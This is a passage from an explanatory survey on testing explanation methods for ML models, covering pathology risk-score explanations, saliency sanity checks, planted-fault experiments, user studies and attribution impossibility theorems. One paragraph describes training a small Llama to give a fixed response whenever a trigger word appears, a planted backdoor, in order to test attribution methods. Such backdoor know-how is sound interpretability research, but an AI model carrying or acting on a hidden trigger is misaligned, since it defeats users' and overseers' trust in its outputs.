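To see what drove the scores, Jiang and colleagues produced heatmaps for six patients with the highest risk. The most influential patches showed mainly poorly differentiated tumour, which has lost its resemblance to normal tissue, and tumour growing into fat. The researchers also analysed gene activity. Schirris and colleagues condensed these findings into a written explanation, which in slightly simpler words is:

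The model gives higher scores to patches that show poorly differentiated or fast-growing tumour, tumour invading fat, or an aggressive-looking border between the tumour and its surroundings. It gives lower scores to patches that show better differentiated tissue or organised infiltration by immune cells.

The evidence for these clauses was uneven from the start. The clause about fat came from patches the model had weighted heavily, while the one about immune cells came from gene activity, which suggested that the low-risk group had more immune cells of certain types. But Jiang and colleagues found no significant correlation between immune cells and the risk score.

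### Sliding a window across the tissue

Schirris and colleagues built a slide viewer that runs the model on any patch the user selects and displays its score. The user finds a border between two kinds of tissue, then shifts the patch in small steps to include more of the second. If the explanation is right, it should predict whether the score rises or falls. Each published example consists of three overlapping patches.

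| Tissue entering the window | Predicted change in risk score | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy glands, next to connective tissue | Down | Up |
| Lymphocytes (a type of immune cell), next to tumour | Down | Up |
| Fat cells mixed with tumour cells | Up | Up, from about 6 to 11 |

Schirris and colleagues report that glands often got very high scores elsewhere too. Lymphocytes only sometimes got the low scores predicted for them. The result for fat was highly consistent. The slides for the talk add a fourth feature that raises the score, "Healthy glandular formation??", and still include the clause about immune cells in the explanation.

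The paper compares the method to finding a black swan, which disproves the claim that all swans are white. A single counterexample refutes an explanation that states a strict rule, but if the explanation describes a tendency, a few exceptions don't refute it, and testing it requires knowing how often it fails. The researchers picked the locations by hand and reported no failure rate.

### More than one thing changes when a window moves

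As glands enter the window on one side, a strip of other tissue leaves on the opposite side. The software also corrects each patch's colours separately, so new tissue at the edge may slightly alter the rest of the image. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally changes something else that matters.

Suppose a model calculates a risk score without using glands, subtracting one point for every tenth of the patch that is connective tissue. If the window slides from a patch that is all connective tissue to one that is 60% connective tissue and 40% glands, the score rises by four points. An observer would probably conclude that the model uses glands as a sign of higher risk.

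The comparison in the gland test has another weakness. According to the written explanation, well-differentiated tissue scores lower than poorly differentiated tissue, but the explanation doesn't compare either with plain connective tissue. Healthy glands could score higher than connective tissue without contradicting it, as long as they scored lower than an aggressive tumour. The report that glands often get very high scores is therefore better evidence against the explanation than the sliding window test, though it doesn't include a count.

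A clear advantage of the method is that every window shows real tissue with its cells in their natural arrangement, which avoids the unnatural images that grey patches create. The user could address much of the objection by adding a control, in which the window slides the same distance in a direction where connective tissue leaves but no glands enter, and repeating both moves at many randomly chosen places.

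Another option is HIPPO, a method described in *Explainable AI for Computational Pathology Identifies Model Limitations and Tissue Biomarkers*, which modifies chosen patches and measures how the prediction for the whole slide changes. The effect on the whole slide matters for the gland result because the model weights its patches, so a gland that scores high on its own may barely affect the patient's score if its weight is small. When researchers applied HIPPO to models that detect the spread of breast cancer, they found that non-tumour tissue could mislead the models and that maps of the patch weights often highlighted regions with no direct influence on the prediction.

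### Independent evidence about fat

The claim about fat can be tested without relying on windows. Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, compared the same model's scores with features that pathologists had identified in the tumours. In 349 patients, the odds of a high-risk score were about eight times as high when cancer cells directly touched fat (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 17), after allowing for how far the tumour had grown and whether it had reached the lymph nodes.

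This is a correlation, so the model could be responding to something that tends to accompany fat contact. But it would be quite a coincidence if the windows and the patient data were both misleading in the same direction. The expectation is also medically reasonable. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a 2026 meta-analysis, links such contact to worse outcomes, although all the studies it covers were retrospective.

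In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 patches in which another survival model had led researchers to notice tumour cells close to fat. The cells touched the fat in about two-thirds of the patches. Among 138 patients whose tumours had no direct contact with fat, closeness alone was not significantly associated with worse survival, but only about a third of these patients had tumour cells close to fat, and the analysis could have missed a modest effect. Being near fat and touching it may therefore mean different things for a patient. Nobody has established which of the two the risk model responds to, and the phrase "invading fat" does not distinguish clearly between them.

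Fat contact, tumour growth and lymph node status together distinguished high-risk from low-risk scores with an AUC of only 0.69, so they leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

### Scoring a sentence with a vision-language model

Sliding a window tests one clause of an explanation at a time. Schirris and colleagues also wanted a single number for how well a whole explanation predicts the model's scores, so they used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can read both images and text. GPT-4o first described the tissue in a patch. It then used that description and a written explanation to predict whether the risk model's score would be high, medium-high, medium-low or low. The researchers reduced these predictions to "high" or "low" and compared them with the actual scores.

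The researchers tested four explanations. The first was the detailed version above. The second was only the crude claim that tumour cells raise the score and lymphocytes lower it. The third reversed that claim, and the fourth was nonsense about cows and camels. They used 132 hand-picked patches from 15 slides. Because the explanations mostly describe what leads to very high or very low scores, the researchers repeated the calculation without the patches whose scores were near the middle.

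| Explanation | AUC, all 132 patches | AUC, 81 patches with scores beyond ±1 | AUC, 29 patches with scores beyond ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Crude | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Crude, reversed | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Cows and camels | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Because GPT-4o had only two possible answers, the AUC is the average of the share of high-scoring patches it called "high" and the share of low-scoring patches it called "low". An AUC of 0.62 could mean, for instance, that it got 70% of the high-scoring patches right and 54% of the low-scoring ones.

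The reversed explanation made GPT-4o's predictions much worse than guessing, so the model was evidently using the text it received and not its prior knowledge of cancer. The contrast between tumour and lymphocytes also has some connection with the risk score, because otherwise reversing it would have made no difference.

#### Why the tie matters

The detailed explanation makes claims about fat, differentiation and the tumour's border that the crude one doesn't. If those claims were both correct and useful for predicting the score, they should have improved the predictions. They didn't, so this test gives no reason to believe them. It also shows that one can delete most of the explanation without losing predictive power, which seems to conflict with the requirement that a good explanation be hard to vary.

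That doesn't make the extra claims false. Schirris and colleagues point out that this test can't detect the rise from 6 to 11 when fat appears, because both scores count as "high". It therefore had almost no chance of showing that the best-supported clause in the explanation was useful. GPT-4o might also have left out the relevant details when it described a patch. The test may also fail to penalise a wrong clause. Both versions say that lymphocytes lower the score, although the sliding-window results had cast doubt on this.

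A fairer comparison would have GPT-4o rank pairs of patches on which the two explanations differ. For example, if two tumour patches are identical except that one contains fat, the detailed explanation predicts which should rank higher, but GPT-4o could only guess from the crude one.

#### How much 29 patches can show

About 72% of the 29 most extreme patches had high scores, which makes 21 high and 8 low. One more correct answer raises the AUC by 1/42 (0.024) on a high patch and by 1/16 (0.06) on a low patch. The difference between 0.77 and 0.79 therefore equals about one more correct answer on a high patch.

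Wording seems to matter more than the content of the extra clauses. If GPT-4o applied the crude explanation and its reversal equally well, their AUCs would add up to 1. On the extreme patches they add up to 0.88, a shortfall six times the gap between the crude and detailed versions.

The paper reports only a modest lead for the crude explanation over the nonsensical cow-and-camel one, with scores of 0.77 ± 0.11 and 0.60 ± 0.11. Several patches come from each slide and may resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Schirris and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model on a small dataset, and that a poor score may reflect GPT-4o's limits in reading medical images. The test needs no labels from pathologists, so repeating it with thousands of patches and a newer model would be straightforward.

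### A heatmap tied to a second experiment

In *A framework for falsifiable explanations of machine learning models*, Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a different way to connect a heatmap with a testable claim. In their framework, a model returns a classification *y* and a map *h*. An explanation is a falsifiable hypothesis that connects *h* with the physical sample, not just its image. Researchers can then test the hypothesis by doing something new to the sample.

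In the stronger version of the framework, the model computes the classification from the map alone:

*h* = *f*(*x*), then *y* = *g*(*h*).

This removes one of the usual doubts about a heatmap's faithfulness, because the answer has to pass through the map.

Their example is a network that detects bowel cancer in infrared images of tissue. It gives each pixel an activation between 0 and 1, then averages the activations over the tissue. If *a* is this average, the network's output for "cancer" is

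- *a* / 0.05, if *a* is at most 0.05
- 1, if *a* is between 0.05 and 0.95
- (1 − *a*) / 0.05, if *a* is above 0.95.

An average activation of 2% or 98%, for example, gives an output of 0.4. The penalty for high average activation stops the network from marking the whole of every cancer sample as tumour. The training labels show only whether each image comes from a cancer patient, not where the tumour is.

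The hypothesis is that activated areas are tumour or tumour-associated tissue. Infrared imaging does not alter the sample, so the researchers could afterwards stain the same tissue with the dyes pathologists normally use. A pathologist marked the tumour regions on the stained sample. The model had no access to the stain, which could have shown that the activated areas were healthy.

The network classified whole slides almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. The overlap between its maps and the pathologist's markings was less impressive. The researchers measured it with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Over 25 slides, the average was 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match. The activated area consistently lay inside the marked area, and in that case a Dice score *D* means that the map covers a share of

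*D* / (2 − *D*) = 0.63 / 1.37 = 46%

of what the pathologist marked.

Whether this confirms the hypothesis depends on its wording. The result is good support for the claim that activated tissue is tumour-related. But Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *How artificial intelligence can explain its decisions*, a press article about the work, says that the activation corresponds "exactly" to the tumour regions, and a map that misses half of them refutes that. Schuhmacher and colleagues call the agreement good and suggest that the gap is partly because tumours are hard to mark on these slides. They don't name a Dice score that would have counted against the hypothesis, which is surprising in a paper about falsifiability.

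The network's design may also contribute to the gap. The output reaches 1 once 5% of the tissue is active, so training does not reward the network for finding the rest of the tumour. A map made this way can reliably locate part of the tumour but show its edges poorly.

Schuhmacher and colleagues also describe a more demanding test, which they did not carry out. One could cut out the activated areas with a laser and sequence their DNA. If the hypothesis is right, those areas should contain more cancer mutations than the rest of the sample.

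## Models with planted faults: whether explanations and people find them

Planting faults in models lets researchers measure how often a heatmap method detects a fault and how often it raises a false alarm. Ordinary models can't be used to measure these rates because nobody knows for certain which of them are faulty. Researchers might stamp a hospital's tag on every X-ray of one class, train many networks on the resulting dataset, confirm that the networks rely on the tag, and count how often the heatmaps highlight it. Repeating the count with networks that ignore tags gives the false-alarm rate.

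### Networks that have learned nothing

The simplest case is a network with no knowledge to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A heatmap that describes what a network has learned should change as the learning disappears. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until these had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, which left them able only to guess on new images.

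Plain gradient heatmaps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation produces sharper heatmaps by discarding negative gradients as it works backwards through the network. These heatmaps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

Integrated Gradients works like Expected Gradients but uses a single reference image. Its pictures still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once, and its rank correlation with the original fell to zero. Someone who only looked at the pictures could easily have missed this change.

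#### The dispute over the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may explain the failures. A handwritten digit on a black background is the only object in the image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and their similar heatmaps may both be correct. They therefore made images with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for a trained network and both objects for a random one.

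Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. Researchers often compare heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. One factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of two heatmaps A and B within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the heatmaps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. Noise therefore passes the test with an excellent score, although it explains nothing.

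They also point out that randomising only the upper layers leaves part of the network intact. Suppose the network computes *f*(*x*) = *g*(φ(*x*)), where φ is the lower layers and *g* the upper ones. If the output of φ doesn't depend on a patch of grass, the output of *g* can't either, whether its weights are trained or random. An accurate heatmap should leave the grass blank before and after randomisation, so we should expect some similarity. Guided Backpropagation also did much better than plain gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of images and measured the effect on the output.

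This defence doesn't cover networks whose layers are all random, where Guided Backpropagation also failed. Yona and Greenfeld's defence does. But if a heatmap of an ordinary photograph looks the same for a trained network and a random one, an auditor can't use it to find out what the trained network learned, even if the heatmap is correct for both. It makes sense to run the test on the kind of images the audit will use and treat a pass as a minimum requirement.

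### Dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to methods that examine a network's internal activity. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

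The paper recommends running the same analysis on *B* copies of the network with random weights. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (*B* + 1).

If none of 100 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers applied this to probes like those in the Alzheimer's study, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the randomised copies.

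The other layers may still contain information about grammar, since much of it is already in the words and random layers pass it along. A probe can therefore do better than guessing by using information from the input. Comparing it with probes on the random copies helps to separate that information from what the network has learned.

Sparse autoencoders also need to be compared on trained and random models. These additional networks describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature has a readable meaning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that automatic ratings of the features' readability were often similar for trained and random language models.

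*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data. On real models, autoencoders with partly random features did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that a feature is real.

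### Faults in data, weights and inputs

A random network is an extreme case, and most auditors look for a specific defect in a network that otherwise works. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 attribution methods on four kinds of fault.

| Fault | How the researchers created it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in the data | They put all birds on a sky background and all dogs on a bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background |
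| Wrong labels in the data | They flipped 10% of the training labels | Heatmaps for an image looked similar whether its label had been right or wrong (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Damaged model | They reset layers to random weights, starting at the top | Guided Backpropagation and related methods barely reacted to changes in the upper layers |
| Unfamiliar inputs | They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other subjects | Some heatmaps looked like those from a network trained on clothing |

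The heatmaps' appearance was again misleading when the inputs were unfamiliar. When a network trained on handwritten digits was given images of clothing, its gradient heatmaps had an SSIM of 0.70 with those from the clothing network, which suggests a fair resemblance. But the rank correlation between the pixels' scores was 0.001, so the two networks ranked the pixels in unrelated orders.

The evidence for success with backgrounds is weaker than it looks. The network had learned the shortcut, since it could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal. The researchers compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that put all the weight on the background. Most methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70, though two scored below 0.1. A second comparison gave much higher scores, from 0.78 to 0.98, but it partly measured each method's agreement with itself, because it adjusted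 the ideal heatmap using the method's own attributions for the background alone.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), a separate group, also questioned whether the ideal heatmap was right in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They trained a network on the same data and found that it was highly accurate with either the background alone or the animal alone. If a network can use either, a heatmap that highlights the animal isn't necessarily wrong.

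### Forcing a network to use the shortcut

Zhou, Booth and colleagues made the original images uninformative so that they could tell whether a network was using a planted feature. They kept each label with probability *r* and flipped it otherwise, so the expected accuracy of a network that used only the original image was at most *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever was larger. With *r* = 0.5, that limit is 50%. They then altered the images that now had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network that scored above 95% had to be using the alteration.

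They trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct heatmap for those networks should put nearly all its attribution in the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, about halfway between a random heatmap and a perfect one.

The heatmaps were worse at showing that a network relied on the absence of a feature. If images of one species have a watermark and images of the other don't, a network can recognise the second species by the empty corner. The heatmap should still highlight that corner, but it often didn't.

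The researchers also considered networks that could use both the bird and the alteration. Suppose *r* = 0.8 and a network reaches 100% accuracy with the alteration, 80% with the bird alone and 50% with neither. The Shapley value of the alteration, measured in accuracy, is

½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35,

and that of the bird is ½ × [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15. The alteration should therefore get 70% of the credit. SHAP followed the expected trend clearly for watermarks as *r* changed, but not for other alterations.

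A similar experiment on beer reviews tested attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word contributes to a language network's summary of a text. Zhou and colleagues labelled the reviews at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, which it could achieve only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

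The paper advises developers to do a "dry run" before explaining the real model, by training a model that must use a known feature and checking that their explanation method highlights it.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the auditor, unlike in a dry run, doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. In each task, images in one class could have a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

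To confirm that a network relied on a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class associated with the shortcut, and sound if fewer than 10% switched with each of the shortcuts.

When an image contained the tag, heatmaps from the faulty networks usually highlighted it, but many heatmaps from the sound networks did too. The table gives the SSIM between the heatmaps and an ideal one that highlights only the tag.

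| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, sound network | Dog breeds, faulty network | Dog breeds, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over several noisy copies of an image. On the dog pictures, the gradient heatmaps of the network without the fault matched the ideal slightly better than those of the faulty network, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that a network relied on the tag. The methods also did poorly at revealing reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

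An auditor who doesn't suspect a tag may have only images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps of such images from faulty and sound networks and concluded that the heatmaps would not alert the auditor. Their evidence is hard to interpret. For hand X-rays, three of the four methods produced heatmaps with an SSIM below 0.4, which the paper classes as weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ between the networks. But heatmaps from two sound networks might differ just as much, and an auditor who noticed a difference still wouldn't know that a tag had caused it.

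#### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced SSIM with a more direct measure. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple drawn shapes, then trained a classifier to tell whether a single explanation came from a faulty or a sound network. They used 70 networks of each kind to train the classifier and the other 30 of each to test it.

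With heatmaps, it was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. The heatmaps therefore contained useful information about the fault, although people often couldn't see it.

This result only partly answers the earlier study, because the classifier was trained on 70 networks with exactly the fault it was looking for. An auditor who does not suspect a particular fault would not have such examples. The result shows that better tools could extract more information from heatmaps, but someone would still have to decide which faults to train them on.

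### Unit tests for explanation methods

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) apply unit testing, which checks small pieces of software one at a time, to attribution methods. They pair artificial data with small networks whose weights they set by hand. Because they know the rule each network follows, they can calculate the expected attributions, usually by setting inputs to zero.

All the methods did well on a simple weighted sum, but rules in which one feature cancels another were harder. In an invented example, a network computes max(0, *x* − 10*c*), with *x* = 3 and *c* = 1. The output is 0 and stays there if either input changes slightly, so both slopes are zero and a gradient method gives both inputs a score of zero. Yet *c* matters, because setting it to 0 would raise the output to 3. The Shapley values are +1.5 for *x* and −1.5 for *c*. In the benchmark's own cancellation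 test, a method that samples Shapley values had an average squared error of 0.055, compared with 0.175 for Integrated Gradients.

The tests also revealed a fault in the software. DeepLIFT, another attribution method, had an error of 62.9 on a task where it should have had almost none. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a popular software library, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Once they corrected it, the error fell to zero. An auditor using the library's default settings on a real model could have blamed the model for the error.

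Lee and colleagues tested explanations of language models by training a small version of Llama to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contains a trigger word. In the version that did this most reliably, removing one word at a time put all the attribution on the trigger. Integrated Gradients put only 4% there, perhaps because it uses points between two words, which correspond to no real text.

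### Are planted faults too crude?

A bright tag or a hand-built rule is simpler than most natural faults, so these experiments may reveal little about real models. This objection is stronger against good results than bad ones. A method that finds a tag that determines every answer may still miss a subtle shortcut, but there is little reason to trust a method with harder faults if it can't find the tag.

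A method that does badly on hand-built networks can do better on trained ones. In the cancellation test, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built networks but only 0.060 on networks that had learned the same task from data. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the rule over many neurons, so the slopes are less likely to vanish completely. They acknowledge that performance on hand-built networks may not reflect performance in practice.

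The image experiments are less open to this criticism because the researchers planted the fault in the data and let an ordinary network learn it. Hospital tags are also realistic, as the markers in the COVID-19 X-rays showed. The experiments' main weakness is how strongly the networks relied on the shortcut. The 2022 study left out every network between its cut-offs of 10% and 85%, and many natural faults probably fall in that range. The COVID-19 classifiers, for example, used markers alongside other shortcuts and some real signs of disease. Varying *r*, as Zhou, Booth and colleagues did, allows such mixtures, and their detection rates would be worth measuring too.

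### What people do with the heatmaps

A method can highlight a fault without anyone acting on it. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and heatmaps made by one of three methods. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

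The median rating for a sound model was 4 with gradient heatmaps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a model that relied on the background, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that these heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1. They usually cited its wrong predictions rather than odd-looking heatmaps.

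Most people can see when a model gets a familiar dog breed wrong, so participants had little need for the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for tasks participants know nothing about. The result is still worrying for detecting shortcuts, because a model that uses one can give correct answers until the shortcut disappears.

The 2022 study repeated the exercise with 200 people and warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. With SmoothGrad heatmaps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 3 for a faulty one, whether or not participants had been warned. Without explanations, the faulty model's median was also 4. The heatmaps seem to have made people more cautious, but they still rated the faulty model at the middle of the scale rather than rejecting it.

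Only one group clearly rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. Its members had been warned, and they used TCAV, which measures how much a network relies on a concept chosen in advance. TCAV can test directly for a fault only if someone already suspects it.

#### Clinicians and biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether doctors do better with medical images. Their randomised trial included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

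Each participant saw two cases without AI, to establish a baseline, and six with AI predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Baseline accuracy was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how it changed.

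| AI predictions | Change without heatmaps, in percentage points | Change with heatmaps, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore doesn't show that heatmaps help. They could have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, but they didn't prevent the loss.

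According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The failure was therefore mostly in how people used the heatmaps. A clinician diagnosing one patient has little time to audit a model and may not know that a highlight on bone is a warning sign.

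Heatmaps also added little in a study without planted bias. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

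### When nothing looks wrong

How much an auditor can conclude from finding nothing odd in a set of heatmaps depends heavily on which images they checked. In the experiment by Cardozo and colleagues, the classifier identified the kind of network from heatmaps 90% of the time when the images contained the planted square and belonged to the class the square marked, but only 59% of the time when the images came from other classes and had no square.

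Suppose one model in ten has this fault and the classifier is equally accurate for faulty and sound models. If the classifier classifies a model as sound, the probability that the model has the fault falls from 10% to about 1% with the first kind of image, but only to about 7% with the second. A person who doesn't know what to look for would probably learn even less.

An auditor can make a clean result more informative by planting the suspected fault, such as an image tag, in a copy of the training data and training the same kind of network on it. The people who will do the audit should then examine heatmaps from both faulty and sound networks, without knowing which are which. If they find the planted tag in 18 of 20 faulty networks and rarely report one in the sound networks, a clean result on the real model is good evidence that it doesn't rely heavily on a similar tag. It is not evidence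 about blur, mislabelled training data or any other fault the auditor didn't plant.

Changing the image and measuring the output works better than a heatmap for a shortcut that affects the whole image, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the colour of skin photographs. If nobody has thought of the shortcut, a test on data from another source, like the one that exposed the faults in the COVID-19 classifiers, is a more useful first step than looking at more heatmaps.

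## A theorem on what attributions can reveal about a model

Experiments with planted faults measure detection rates only for the networks and faults tested, so they can't show what an attribution guarantees about an untested model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) answer part of that question mathematically in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, concluding that methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients "can provably fail to improve on random guessing for inferring model behaviour".

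### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and income gets a positive attribution. The applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. Researchers call this a question of recourse. An auditor looking for shortcuts wants to know whether the model depends at all on a feature such as postcode.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat such questions as statistical tests. A test chooses between two sets of models. For the income question, the null set contains every model whose score doesn't rise when this applicant's income goes up a little, and the alternative set contains every model whose score does. The auditor sees only the attribution *a* and has to decide which set the model came from. Let *h*(*a*) be the probability that the auditor answers "alternative" on seeing *a*. Then

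sensitivity = the lowest value of *h*(*a*) for any model in the alternative set

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − *h*(*a*) for any model in the null set.

Sensitivity is therefore a guaranteed detection rate, and 1 minus specificity is the worst-case false-alarm rate. An auditor who ignores the attribution and answers "alternative" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two always add up to 1 for blind guessing, so a useful test must have a sum greater than 1.

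### Two models with the same attribution

A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let the feature *t* be spread evenly between −1 and 1. With only one feature, the Shapley value is the model's output minus its average output. Compare

*f*(*t*) = *t*

*g*(*t*) = −0.5 if *t* is below 0, and 1 − *t* otherwise.

| | *f* | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Output at *t* = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Output at *t* = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
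| Output at *t* = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average output from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value at *t* = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At *t* = 0.5, raising the feature raises the output of *f* and lowers the output of *g*, but the prediction and the attribution are the same for both. If the auditor answers "rises" with probability *q* on seeing 0.5, the answer is correct with probability *q* for *f* and 1 − *q* for *g*. No rule for interpreting the number can avoid this trade-off, because the number is the same for *f* and *g*.

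### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference inputs. Integrated Gradients uses a single reference input, so the average is the output for that input. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. In a model that adds one curve per feature, SHAP gives each feature the height of its curve at the feature's value, minus the curve's average height.

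The class of possible models must also be moderately rich. Roughly, it has to be possible to keep a model's behaviour near the input and change it further away, where at least some of the reference inputs lie. Bilodeau and colleagues say that neural networks easily meet this condition. Under these conditions, any test that uses the attribution to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart has

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

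The proof uses the same idea as the example. Suppose a model must fall from 0.6 to 0.4 as *t* goes from 0.4 to 0.6. That stretch covers a tenth of the range and contributes 0.05 to the average. If the model returns about −0.056 everywhere else, the average is 0 and the attribution at 0.5 is again 0.5. Choosing a different value for the rest of the range can produce any other attribution without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

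Changing the reference data can change an attribution in the same way, even if the model stays fixed. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model computing *x*₁ − *x*₂², for an input with *x*₂ = 4 and independent features. If *x*₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average of *x*₂² is 13 and the Shapley value of *x*₂ is −16 + 13 = −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. The slope in *x*₂ is −8 in both cases, so raising *x*₂ lowers the output whether its attribution is negative or positive.

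The theorem applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients because they satisfy completeness and linearity, but these methods can't guarantee an answer to a question about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem as a conflict between desirable properties, describing it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The result is also about the worst case. A positive attribution for income might be a good guide for most of the models a bank could train, and a test could then be right most of the time. But the auditor needs a reason from outside the attribution to believe this. Without one, the guaranteed detection rate is no higher than the worst false-alarm rate. When the two rates are equal, the formula for the horse classifiers returns the initial 10%, whatever the heatmap highlights.

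### Does the model depend on the feature at all?

If a model completely ignores a feature, such as the postcode, that feature's exact Shapley value is zero, provided that the method fills in missing features without regard to the values of the other features. A nonzero value therefore proves that the model depends on the feature for at least some inputs.

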